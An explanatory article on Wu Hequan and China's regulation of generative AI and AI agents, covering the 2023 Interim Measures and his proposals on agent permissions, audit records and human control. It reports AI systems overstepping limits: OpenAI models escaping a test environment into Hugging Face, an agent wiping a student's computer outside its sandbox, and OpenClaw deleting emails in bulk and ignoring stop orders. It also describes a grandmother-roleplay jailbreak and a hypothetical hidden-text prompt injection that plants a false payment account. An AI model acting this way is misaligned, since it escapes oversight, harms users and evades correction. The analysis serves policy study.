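# Wu Hequan on China's approach to AI regulation: balancing development and security

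## Who is Wu Hequan, and what does he mean by AI security?

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨, born in Guangzhou in 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national body of elected leading engineers that advises the state on technology. He worked on optical fibre, mobile networks and internet protocols before becoming a public commentator on the internet, digital security and artificial intelligence.

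The Chinese government's declared policy on the last of these is to pursue AI development and security together and give them equal weight. This principle appears in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover chatbots, image generators and similar services. Wu comments on this field occasionally and briefly, as an engineer, and most of his readers know him from state newspapers.

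### Career and posts

Wu studied at the Wuhan University of Posts and Telecommunications and later developed digital and optical communication systems. The academy elected him in 1999, according to a short biography in the journal *Science & Technology Review*, on the same page as Han (2020), *从防治新冠病毒流行病实践中获取教益*. The biography also lists him as an adviser to China Information Communication Technologies Group, a state-owned equipment maker, and a former president of the Internet Society of China, an industry association. He was vice-president of the academy from 2002 to 2010.

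In 2024 the World Internet Conference (WIC), a Beijing-based international organisation that holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, gave Wu one of its first Distinguished Contribution Awards. Its profile of him, published as China Daily's *Individual Recipient of the 2024 World Internet Conference Distinguished Contribution Award* (2025), credits him with leading major projects for 3G, 4G and 5G networks and with helping to spread IPv6, the addressing system that lets many more devices connect to the internet. For years he took part in the study groups of ITU-T, the United Nations body for telecommunication standards. By May 2025 he had attended the Wuzhen summit eleven years in a row and chaired the jury of the WIC's science and technology awards for nine years.

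None of these posts gives Wu the power to make AI rules. He was a delegate to the Eighth National People's Congress, the national legislature, in the 1990s. He later sat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly, but his last term there ended in 2013, ten years before the Interim Measures. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China, not Wu, chairs the WIC's committee on AI, according to *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (Xing, 2026). Academicians do advise ministries, often in private, so Wu may have had some influence that isn't on the public record. His WIC profile lists many achievements but doesn't mention any part in drafting AI rules.

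The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting of the Interim Measures. It supervises online content and data handling, but its officials also promote the industry. At the 2025 Wuzhen summit, its chief engineer, Wu Dong, said that China would keep prioritizing AI development in the 2026–30 five-year plan (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). Wu Dong and Wu Hequan are different people, but English articles that give only the surname can make them easy to confuse.

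### Generative AI, agents and the word *anquan*

Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. An AI agent also plans and carries out tasks by using tools, data and other software, with limited human direction. Ma (2026), in *科技观察:“端侧智能体”将走向何方*, gives an example from February 2026, when so many users told the Chinese agent Qwen to order milk tea for them that its servers crashed at one point. The difference matters for regulation because a chatbot's mistake does damage only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may already have placed the order or sent the file.

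The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, crime or political threats. Translators of Chinese policy texts usually have to choose between the two, and they tend to choose "security". For example, Yao (2025), *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, has a Chinese summary containing the official phrase about giving development and security equal weight, followed by an English article that uses "security" throughout. An English reader will think of hackers and spies, while a Chinese reader may also think of a model that gives a patient the wrong diagnosis.

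Chinese engineers make further distinctions within AI security. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the academy's journal, divides the risks of large language models into those that arise inside the model and those that arise when people use it. This distinction differs from the one between accidents and attacks, because a flaw inside a model can cause an accident or give an attacker a way in.

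### The speech of 9 August 2023

The eleventh Internet Security Conference (ISC 2023) opened six days before the Interim Measures took effect, with Wu as honorary chairman. Ma (2023) reported his remarks at the event in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局”*, for the newspaper *Global Times*.

Wu began with development, saying that digitisation was a national strategy and that AI would reshape how people produce and consume digital content. He expected a more general kind of AI to draw on both knowledge and data. A single model could then serve several lines of business through transfer learning, which means applying what a model has learned on one task to another, and this would help reduce power use and cost.

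Wu said digital security always follows the proverb 道高一尺，魔高一丈, "the righteous gain a foot and the demon gains ten." In the proverb the attacker stays ahead, which is a stronger claim than the usual paraphrase that attack and defence both keep evolving. He therefore argued that older protections urgently needed upgrading. He wanted companies to replace hardware-based, fragmented and poorly coordinated protection with cloud-based services. He also wanted security firms to build one systematic framework for operating these services and supply it to every industry, so that their customers could protect their data and trade secrets.

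A car-parts maker with three factories, for example, might have a separate firewall (a device that filters network traffic) at each one and antivirus software from another supplier on its office computers. One evening, an intruder logs in at the first factory with a clerk's stolen password, and an hour later uses the same account to copy drawings from a server at the second. Two devices each record something slightly odd, but nobody compares the records. Under Wu's scheme, the company would pay a security firm to gather the records from all three sites in one system. The firm's staff or software would detect the account in two places, block it everywhere, and watch for the same intruder at other customers.

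This advice on network defence is sound enough, but it carries a risk that Ma's report does not mention. The security firm can see into every customer's systems, so a mistake by the firm or a breach of its own systems may harm all its customers at once. In 2018, according to the WIC's profile, Wu called for decentralised, multi-layered security in industrial networks, supported by blockchain technology. The two approaches can be combined by having a shared service monitor layered defences at each site, but a cautious buyer would want to know how much to centralise.

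The advice also suited the audience. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told the same conference that governments and businesses had bought a great deal of equipment and still could not see their opponents' attacks. He then described his company's library of attack samples as the largest in the world. Security firms stood to profit from Wu's recommendation, so applause at ISC is weak evidence of its merits, though the recommendation may still be right.

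Little of the remedy concerns AI. Fragmented defences would be just as much of a problem for the car-parts maker if it had never used an AI model. In Ma's account, Wu presents AI as the new setting in which companies must defend themselves, and does not mention AI systems that cause harm through their own behaviour, such as by inventing facts, yielding to manipulative requests, or pursuing tasks by means their makers never intended.

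Other speakers did discuss such matters. Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), another member of the academy, listed three weaknesses in AI models based on deep learning: nobody can explain their outputs, because the network is a black box; nobody can determine in advance what they will learn, because they depend so heavily on their training examples; and nobody can reason properly about the results, because the computation runs forward and cannot be reversed. Zhou described how users had obtained Windows licence codes from ChatGPT by asking it to play a grandmother who recites them as a lullaby. His remedy was a small second model that screens the large model's inputs and outputs. Luo Fengying, an official of the Party's central cyberspace office, which operates together with the CAC, worried about whether generated information is accurate and true, and about the values it carries. Speakers at the same conference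 thus used *anquan* to cover theft, faulty reasoning and politically unwelcome content, and Wu Hequan's reported remedy addressed theft.

Chinese discussion has since moved towards the parts he left out. The China Academy of Information and Communication Technology (中国信息通信研究院), a state research institute, argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI security differs from older network and data security in that risks arise in more varied and complex places, defences are still exploratory, testing is harder, and traditional management fits badly. If the institute is right, better network security is necessary for AI but far from sufficient.

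In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, report the case alongside a Beijing forum on AI ethics, where Zeng Yi said that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and that current models had so far shown fewer than 30. A well-run cloud security service might have helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion sooner, but it could not have explained why OpenAI's models went there or helped OpenAI predict that they would.

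The slogan "security as a service" (安全即服务) has changed its meaning. Wu endorsed it from the stage at ISC 2023, where it was the theme and meant companies buying protection from security firms. In November 2026 Xing used it in a heading for Zeng's proposal that the government help the AI industry find and repair hidden dangers in its own AI systems.

### Dated statements

At least two of Wu's statements bear directly on AI and its risks, and others touch on neighbouring questions. In order of date:

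- 2018, Wuzhen summit: a call for decentralised, multi-layered security in industrial networks. The source is the WIC's profile of him, which China Daily carried on 27 May 2025.
- 9 August 2023, opening of ISC 2023: the remarks on AI and cloud-based security services. The outlet is *Global Times*, in Ma's 2023 report.
- Undated, on receiving the WIC award of 2024: a hope for more international cooperation on technology and internet governance, without specific mention of AI. The source is again the WIC's profile of May 2025.
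- March 2026, interview with the newspaper *China Economic Times*: warnings about AI agents, with proposals for permissions, audit records and human control. English excerpts appeared on page 9 of the print edition of 2 March, as China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Wu speaks at many industry events, so further statements on AI very probably exist.

### How far the sources can be trusted

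Ma quotes only one sentence of the 2023 remarks directly, the blandest, in which Wu says that digital security must explore new models to suit complex digital settings. Ma paraphrases the rest, placing Wu's expectations of AI near the top of the article and his remedy near the end. The remedy follows a complaint by Howie Xu, an executive of the American firm Palo Alto Networks, about uncoordinated defences, and a line in which Ma says that Chinese experts agreed. Wu may never have meant to answer Xu. His silence about the behaviour of models is also weak evidence, because he may have discussed it at length in a passage that Ma cut.

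Wu gave the 2026 interview to one newspaper, and China Daily selected and published excerpts in English as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). The academy then posted that version on its own website. The excerpts leave out the interviewer's questions, so a reader cannot tell which points Wu raised himself. The headline uses "must", while the closing sentence uses only "should" for the same idea, that humans "should always retain control". "Regulations" in the English text could translate a Chinese word for binding law or one for looser norms, a difference that matters for a study of regulation.

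*Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, and *China Daily* answers to the Party's publicity department. Neither the editors of such papers nor an academician has much reason to air objections to state policy in them. Chinese speakers routinely open with statements like Wu's description of digitisation as a national strategy, so it is not good evidence of his personal beliefs. The absence of criticism doesn't prove that he agrees with the policy either. The editor's note to the interview says that the views are not necessarily those of *China Daily*, so his proposals can't be treated as official policy just because they appeared there.

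The reports are good evidence of what Wu proposed in public and when, but poor evidence of how strongly he holds those proposals or what he would give up for them if development and security conflicted.

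## How do China's 2023 rules weigh development against security, and where does Wu stand?

The Interim Measures had been public for less than four weeks when Wu spoke at ISC 2023. Luo Fengying of the CAC told the same audience that the measures aimed to promote generative AI, applied only to services open to the public, and left research in companies and universities unaffected. China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023) reported Luo's remarks but did not quote Wu. No public comment by Wu on the Interim Measures or on inclusive and prudent regulation has come to light, so both positions can be attributed only to the state.

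The closest Wu has come to discussing graded regulation is in his March 2026 China Daily interview, where he recommends tighter permissions for riskier tasks. But he was discussing how much freedom an AI agent should have, not which services the state should supervise.

### What the Measures require

The CAC approved the Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, but the order issuing them is dated 10 July. The Chinese text of the order, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), names the heads of seven departments: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Such departmental rules rank below laws passed by the national legislature.

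The rules have 24 articles, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides in English. Article 2 limits the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would usually mean blocking it.

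Article 3 sets out the principle that development and security have equal weight. It also commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" regulation ("tolerant and cautious" in AGORA's translation), the official phrase for giving a new technology room to grow while watching for risks and stepping in when they appear. The article adds classified and graded regulation, under which duties depend on the type of service and its level of risk. It provides no test for cases where development and security conflict. Nor does it list the classes or grades, which Article 16 leaves for the departments to work out later.

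The duties in Article 4 vary in strictness. Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values", and the article bans outright any content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or harms the nation's image. Providers must take "effective measures" against discrimination on grounds including race, faith, sex, age, profession and health when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service. The same standard applies to accuracy. A provider that tried hard to comply therefore has a much stronger defence if its chatbot gives a biased answer than if it produces a separatist slogan.

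Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Providers must also label generated images and video under earlier rules on synthetic media. When they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". These services must undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file details of the algorithms with the regulator. According to Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang's study of the Measures in *Cambridge Forum on AI*, a filing covers the form of the service, its uses, the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it, and the provider has ten days to report a change.

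Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, publish criticism or order corrections. They can also suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC had issued the draft alone on 11 April and taken comments until 10 May. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), who translated it into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, considered its rules on training data and on the accuracy of generated content novel. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as a makeshift attempt to assert control over what language models produce. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*,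 a comparison by the law firm Han Kun (2023), shows the main differences between the draft and the Interim Measures.

| Subject | Draft of 11 April 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if no service reaches the public |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
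| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service offered to the public | Only services able to sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

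Lawyers disagree about how much the exemption for research and internal use changed. The draft already referred to serving the public, so a laboratory with no public product could have argued that the rules didn't cover it. Asia Society therefore calls the new wording a clarification. In *平衡与发展*, the Han Kun lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) see a real reduction in the burden on developers and on the many companies that wanted to use such tools in the office, and they cite the exemption as an example of the inclusive and prudent approach. Even if it only clarified the draft, a written exemption gives a company planning a large investment more certainty.

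The change on training data probably helped developers most. Read literally, the draft would have made it impossible to train a large language model lawfully, because nobody can guarantee the truth of hundreds of billions of words, many of them from novels, advertisements and forum arguments. Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this and the parallel change on generated content as a move from strict liability towards negligence, so the provider now has to take proper care rather than guarantee a result.

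Dropping the fine had a limited effect. The maximum was about 14,000 US dollars, which would not have troubled Baidu or Alibaba, and the laws that Article 21 refers to carry far larger fines. PwC China (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, takes the deletion as a sign that regulators prefer to guide companies first and punish them later.

New provisions in Articles 5 and 6 of the final text also encourage the use of generative AI in every industry and support public platforms for training data and the sharing of computing power. The drafters added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the legal basis in Article 1.

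Yet the drafters also strengthened security in the same article. A side-by-side text from the law firm Zhong Lun (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows that the draft's stated purpose was the healthy development and standardised use of generative AI, and that the final version adds national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Although the drafters relaxed the technical duties a good deal, they hardly relaxed the political ones. They removed a vague clause about anything that might disrupt economic or social order from the list of forbidden content, but added harm to national security and to the country's image.

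Six more departments had joined the CAC by then, including the planning commission and the science ministry, whose work is to promote growth and technology. Their inclusion is better evidence of concern for development than their place in the list of signatories. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* emphasizes that they come ahead of the industry and police ministries, but that is the usual order of precedence in Chinese government documents and reveals nothing about influence. The Japanese legal scholar Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the result a sharp turn from a text dominated by control to one that makes more allowance for innovation.

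### The same model inside and outside a university

Suppose a university in Wuhan adapts a language model to help its staff and students search the library and summarise papers. The public cannot use it, so the Interim Measures do not apply, although the laws on copyright, personal information and cybersecurity still do. If the model gives a chemistry student a dangerous recipe, the Measures do not require anyone to correct it.

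The following summer, the admissions office puts the model on the university's website to answer applicants' questions. The model is unchanged, but the university is now a provider and is responsible for the chatbot's output as its producer. It must have lawful sources for its training data, probably including any data it collected while the project was exempt. It also has to say who the service is for, sign an agreement with registered users and open a channel for complaints. Since many applicants are 17, it needs measures to stop minors from relying on the chatbot too much.

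The university needs a security assessment if its chatbot could sway public opinion or mobilise people, but the Measures define neither term. A chatbot that discusses only fees and dormitories might not need one, while one that will talk about anything probably would. The April draft required an assessment for every public service, regardless of its potential influence.

Then the chatbot quotes an applicant the wrong tuition fee, and the applicant turns down another university because of it. The draft required generated content to be true, so the error alone would have put the university in breach. Under the final text, the university can point to the steps it took to make answers accurate. The applicant can complain to the regulator, but the Measures contain no provision on compensation.

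The duties thus depend on a model's exposure to the public rather than its capabilities. This makes sense for propaganda and slander, which do harm by reaching an audience, but much less sense for accidents during development. If a Chinese laboratory had run the internal test from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Interim Measures would not have covered the test, though the intrusion would have broken other laws.

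### Equal weight, or development first?

Taken literally, Article 3 ranks neither aim above the other. Officials often speak in the same way. For example, the vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, told a forum in Wuzhen that development and security must advance together (China Daily, 2025). Equal weight is a problem because almost any decision is compatible with it. The CAC could have used it to justify both the strict draft in April and the lenient text in July.

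Other officials put development first and treat security as a condition. Wu Dong, for example, promised that China would keep prioritising AI development, according to Li. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet, said in April 2026 that promoting development was still the priority, but that economic sense and "social acceptability" had to balance it. She meant that scientists should not settle AI's direction alone and that the public needed to be part of the discussion, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communication Technology argues that the industry can grow sustainably only with a "security core" built into its "development flywheel".

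Some Chinese jurists go further and regard development as a means to security. In a commentary published the day after the Measures appeared, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) called failure to develop the greatest insecurity, in a heading that Angela Zhang quotes. Zou and Zhang report that Wang Liming, another law professor, considers falling behind in technology the most serious danger for China. This view has some merit, because a country that depends on foreign models and chips can lose access to both. But the same reasoning could justify scrapping almost any safeguard that slows a company down, including those that protect people from the company's product.

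The Measures are best described as putting development first, with security as a condition. Nearly all the changes between April and July made it easier to build and sell models, and the exemption covers risky as well as harmless research. But the security condition is narrower than the word *anquan* suggests. It is strict on political content that reaches the public and fairly loose on accidents.

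### Do the rules protect the public?

Angela Zhang, a law professor who was then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the Measures offer ordinary people little protection and serve mainly to encourage the industry. She draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that laws influence people partly by informing them about prevailing attitudes and helping them coordinate, apart from any threat of punishment. In China, she argues, officials and judges answer to their superiors and have wide discretion, so they study new rules for hints of what the leadership wants. A rule that several departments have bargained over is also a more credible hint than one official's speech.

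She then applies this to the Measures. Many of the duties repeat existing law without making it clearer. For example, providers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the text does not settle what counts as infringement, which companies and authors are disputing. The softening of the draft, on the other hand, gave investors new information. A campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars, and youth unemployment had passed 20 per cent by June 2023. The leadership needed to restore confidence, and the government itself invested in AI, supplied data for it and bought it.

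Zhang expects the authorities to act decisively once a danger becomes obvious, but worries that by then it might be too late to reverse. Security assessments concentrate on content and neglect other hazards. She also cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024 and regulators had approved only about 40. This is limited evidence of a gap, since some of the other models may have been waiting for approval or had no public users.

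Her claim about protection is a little too strong. The duties to handle complaints, safeguard users' data and look after minors are real, and she notes that China was the first country to require a licence before certain generative AI services could launch. She reconciles this strictness with her argument by saying that China controls information tightly but is friendly to industry. On that account, licensing protects the state's control of public debate much more than it protects a patient or a borrower. How far the remaining duties protect people depends on how often regulators enforce them, but her evidence is mostly the text of the rules and their political background.

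Zou and Zhang find a heavier burden on providers. Earlier Chinese rules usually separated those who produce content from those who merely transmit it, but the Measures treat an AI provider as both, so it is liable both for producing unlawful content and for failing to stop its spread. Zou and Zhang partly defend this because a company's training choices shape what its model produces, but they would add "safe harbours", which exempt providers that meet set conditions. They also object that the developer of a base model and the maker of a small application built on it have the same obligations, despite the promise of graded regulation.

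Article 4 of the Measures places duties on users without a clear means of enforcing them, and users whom a provider wrongly expels have no stated right of appeal. The Measures also do not help people who suffer harm to prove the cause or claim damages. Zou and Zhang want China to settle liability in a general AI law, which the State Council added to its legislative plan in June 2023.

Their proposal would give base-model developers more room and supervise applications more closely. The drawback is that the maker of a small application often cannot fix a fault that arose in training, and the company that could fix it would face less scrutiny. Angela Zhang's complaint about lax regulation is compatible with their complaint about excessive burdens, because she is mainly concerned with harm to the public and they are mainly concerned with liability for content.

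As far as is known, the Chinese government has not publicly answered Angela Zhang's article. Luo, who explained the rules at ISC 2023 months earlier, agrees with her about their aim. He worried about accuracy, but more of his reported remarks concerned what the rules do not cover and the shortage of good training data. Yao, a scholar at Fudan University, unofficially defends China's approach, arguing that the country is writing its rules alongside innovation and can guard against the risks as they develop.

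### Binding rules since 2023

The Interim Measures remain in force, and the government has since added to them. In March 2025, the CAC and three other departments issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a mandatory technical standard. The labelling Measures require both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must also check for labels, so AI providers are no longer solely responsible.

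Since 1 January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has also included an article on AI. It combines state support for algorithms, training data and computing power with ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. National legislation, which ranks above departmental rules, now addresses AI development and security together.

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued provisional measures for human-like interactive services, such as AI companions that keep up an emotional relationship with a user. According to a University of Cologne blog post on the rules, regulators now treat emotional dependence as a separate risk. The measures are an example of classified regulation, since they impose duties on one type of service. They also followed the inclusive and prudent pattern, in that companies built the products first and regulators acted once people had grown attached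 to them. That order may be tolerable for a harm that builds up over months, but it would be a poor way to handle an accident that unfolds within hours.

Unlike the Interim Measures, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance and does not bind companies. The Measures probably cover an AI agent that is offered to the public and writes to its user, because Article 22 defines generative AI by its ability to produce content. However, the duties they impose concern what the agent writes and barely address its actions, such as what it does with the user's bank account.

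## What limits does Wu want on AI agents?

Wu's fullest comments on AI are about what agents do, which the Interim Measures barely address. In the interview that China Daily excerpted in March 2026, he said that people should set an agent's permissions according to risk, keep a complete record of its behaviour and make the final decisions themselves. He discussed agents again in June, July and November, and in November he addressed a gap in his March remarks.

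### Why agents are useful, and what can go wrong

Wu starts from the weaknesses of large language models. He says they calculate the most probable output without really perceiving or understanding the physical world, and are prone to "hallucinations", or invented facts. They also struggle to finish practical jobs in factories.

He says agents have two abilities that help. Through "closed-loop iteration", an agent tries something, stores the experience in its memory and avoids repeating its mistakes. Through "toolchain integration", it can consult outside databases and other models. For example, a plain language model asked for the price of steel bolts may produce a plausible number, while an agent can look the price up in a supplier's catalogue. If the catalogue is out of date, the agent can record that in its memory and use a different one next time.

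In July Wu told an industry conference that agents were the key to making up for large models' imprecision, according to ifeng Tech's *邬贺铨院士：2030年国内智能体服务Token流量占比将达75%* (2026). He forecast that by 2030 agents and their services would account for 75 per cent of China's traffic in tokens, the small units of text that models process, while conversation's share would fall from about half in 2025 to 12 per cent.

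An agent is still built around a language model, which has to interpret whatever the tools return. Most of the risks Wu describes come from the same abilities he praises.

Wu says that agents have no effective way to verify what they have learned, so they easily absorb false information into their memory and build faulty reasoning on it. When several agents work together, they may also make conflicting decisions or compete for resources.

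An autonomous agent may exceed its authority. Li Xinling reported in *China Youth Daily* that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described such a case at a computing conference in October 2026. His student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. Wu warns that liability is very hard to determine after such an accident, because the cause may lie in the model's training, the tools, the agent's memory or an ambiguous human instruction.

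Wu's remaining worry is about what agents can access. A hacker who takes over an agent can reach the apps, databases and tools it uses, and careless handling of the information it holds about its user can expose private data. These risks are similar to the intrusion and theft he discussed at ISC 2023, but the other two groups of risk, which concern the behaviour of the AI itself, are new in his reported remarks.

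### The remedies, applied to a purchase

Wu would give AI agents full permission for simple information queries but set strict thresholds for operations that involve money or privacy. For example, an agent buying cooking oil for a restaurant could compare prices on its own but would need the owner's approval before paying.

This stops the agent from spending her money on its own, but it doesn't protect her from what the agent reads. A fraudster could use hidden text on a web page to tell visiting agents that her usual supplier has changed its bank account. The agent would pick up the false account number during a price search, the kind of task Wu considers safe enough for full permission.

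Wu also suggests that users require agents to propose plans instead of carrying them out directly. The owner would then see a proposed payment of 3,400 yuan with the account number, and could catch the fraud by comparing that number with an old invoice. She couldn't do this if the plan gave only the supplier's name.

The audit record Wu wants would cover the agent's decision-making, its use of tools and every change to its memory. After a fraudulent payment, the money would already be gone, but the owner could use the record to find the page that supplied the number, delete the false entry and check whether any other payments had used the same number.

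Wu addressed this better in November, in remarks that Cui Shuang reported in *Science and Technology Daily*. He proposed checks before an agent starts work, an audit of its behaviour while it runs, and tracing and evidence-gathering afterwards. An audit during the purchase could flag the unfamiliar account before the bank sent anything. Wu also wanted a platform to monitor the security of running agents. He explained that agents, unlike traditional apps, learn, change and may call on other agents. That is a good reason not to rely on a single check at the start.

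Wu advises widening an agent's authority gradually, starting with simple, low-risk tasks. This would limit the owner's losses while she gets to know the agent. She might let it pay for orders under 200 yuan after a good month, and under 1,000 yuan after a good year. But a patient fraudster can deliver honestly on small orders and wait for a large one. Wu does not mention when the agent's authority should be reduced. Under an industry standard that Chinese companies and institutes began drafting in September, an agent would receive permissions for a particular task and lose them when it ends, as Cui explained in another article.

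The oil supplier may also have an agent. Wu wants common communication protocols and interfaces, which would help both agents interpret an order the same way, so that the owner doesn't receive twelve cases instead of twelve bottles. In June he named three bottlenecks in industry: the lack of standards between different makers' agents, weak computing power in factory equipment, and the conflict between predictable machine control and AI's random reasoning (Cheng, 2026, *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2026年产业正式迈入智能体工业互联网新阶段*). A common protocol makes messages easier to understand but doesn't ensure that they are true, so the supplier's agent could still pass on the false account number.

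Finally, Wu calls for regulations that set limits on agents' permissions and improve how users consent to data access. The owner could then give the agent access to her invoices but not her payroll. Her consent would not prevent the agent from sending those invoices to a stranger, so she would also need a limit on what it can send.

### Approval, trust and blame

How well Wu's limits work depends largely on whether they are instructions to the agent or restrictions enforced outside it, because an agent can lose its instructions. In February 2026 a company executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. Cui reported that during a long task the software compressed its working text and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Several orders to stop had no immediate effect, and the executive had to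 shut down the computer by hand.

A user who followed Wu's advice to demand a plan first might give an agent much the same instruction. The advice is safe only if separate software blocks the deletion or payment until a person approves it. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, told a Shanghai forum in September that instructions in ordinary language are inherently ambiguous. He cited tests in which about 80 per cent of the prohibitions given to agents could be bypassed, Zhang Yuting reported for *Southern Metropolis Daily*. Wu's phrase "permission system" suggests a software block of this kind, but he does not say so explicitly.

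Requiring human approval takes time, even when it works. Another Ant executive told the same forum about a company where 30,000 employees had 100,000 active agents. If each agent asked for approval ten times a day, the average employee would have to answer 33 requests a day, and many people would soon approve them without reading. The trade site CBINEWS argues that requiring approval for every action would destroy most of the value of autonomy, and that people should set the boundaries instead. Wu's grading by risk largely does this, since the restaurant owner has to approve payments but not price searches. She still has to choose the threshold for approval, and if it is low, a suspicious payment will be hard to spot among dozens of ordinary ones.

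A deeper problem with gradual authorisation is that good behaviour on easy tasks may not predict behaviour on hard ones. An agent that makes small purchases flawlessly for a month may still negotiate a year's supply contract badly. Li Peigen, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in October that reasoning models do well at medium complexity but can become systematically unstable at higher complexity, according to Song Jie of the financial outlet Yicai. Length alone also makes mistakes more likely, and Wei warned that even a 2 per cent rate of wrong decisions builds up over time. If the errors are independent, an agent with that rate will finish a five-step task without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, but a fifty-step task only about 36 per cent of the time.

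Wu hopes the record can be used to quickly identify who should be held accountable. It can show that the agent took the account number from a fraudulent page, but not whether the agent's maker should have screened the page or the owner should have checked the number. Chen Liang, dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, told the Shanghai forum that agents cannot bear legal responsibility because they do not understand the consequences of their actions. He would assign responsibility to whoever controls the system, can prevent the risk or profits from the agent's behaviour. In the restaurant's case, these may be different parties.

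The Supreme People's Court has since issued an opinion that bases liability for generative AI software on fault, so harm alone is not enough to make someone liable. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, according to the official commentary, the more autonomous the software is, the greater the duty of care of its developers and providers relative to users. Wu's record would be valuable evidence of fault under this rule. But he doesn't say who should keep it, and a company that keeps the only record of its own agent controls the evidence against itself. A full record would also contain a lot of private data, which would add to the privacy risk that Wu wants to reduce.

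### How the official framework compares

Two months after the interview, the CAC and two other departments published policy opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first systematic Chinese attempt to govern agents as a separate subject. According to Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, the opinions divide decisions into three tiers, from those reserved for people to those an agent may make alone. The tiers resemble Wu's permission system, but the idea is common among engineers, and the timing doesn't show that he influenced the opinions. Nair calls the opinions binding, although Chinese departments normally use such documents to set policy, not to impose enforceable duties on companies.

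The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, compiled it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The English title translates *anquan* as "safety", but the text covers both accidents and attacks. The framework's opening principles give development and security equal weight, yet the same sentence calls innovation and development the first priority.

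TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists four kinds of risk specific to agents:

- misuse of identity and permissions, including excessive authorisation and stolen credentials;
- faulty reasoning and planning, including misunderstood intentions and hijacked goals;
- hijacked or poisoned tools, and false data that tools return;
- distorted, contaminated or stolen memory.

Wu makes most of the same points in his interview, in less technical language. He gives more prominence to conflict between agents. TC260 does not list this among the four, although it warns of group failures among robots and other machines with AI. The framework is more precise about tools. Besides Wu's worry that a hacker will reach a tool through the agent, it covers attacks that reach the agent through a tool, as the fraudulent web page does in the restaurant example.

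Wu and TC260 also measure risk differently. Wu bases permissions on the task, with information queries at one end and finance and privacy at the other. TC260 grades risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Wu's scheme should include scale too. An agent that overpays by 50 yuan is a nuisance to one restaurant, but the same fault across ten million users could cost them 500 million yuan.

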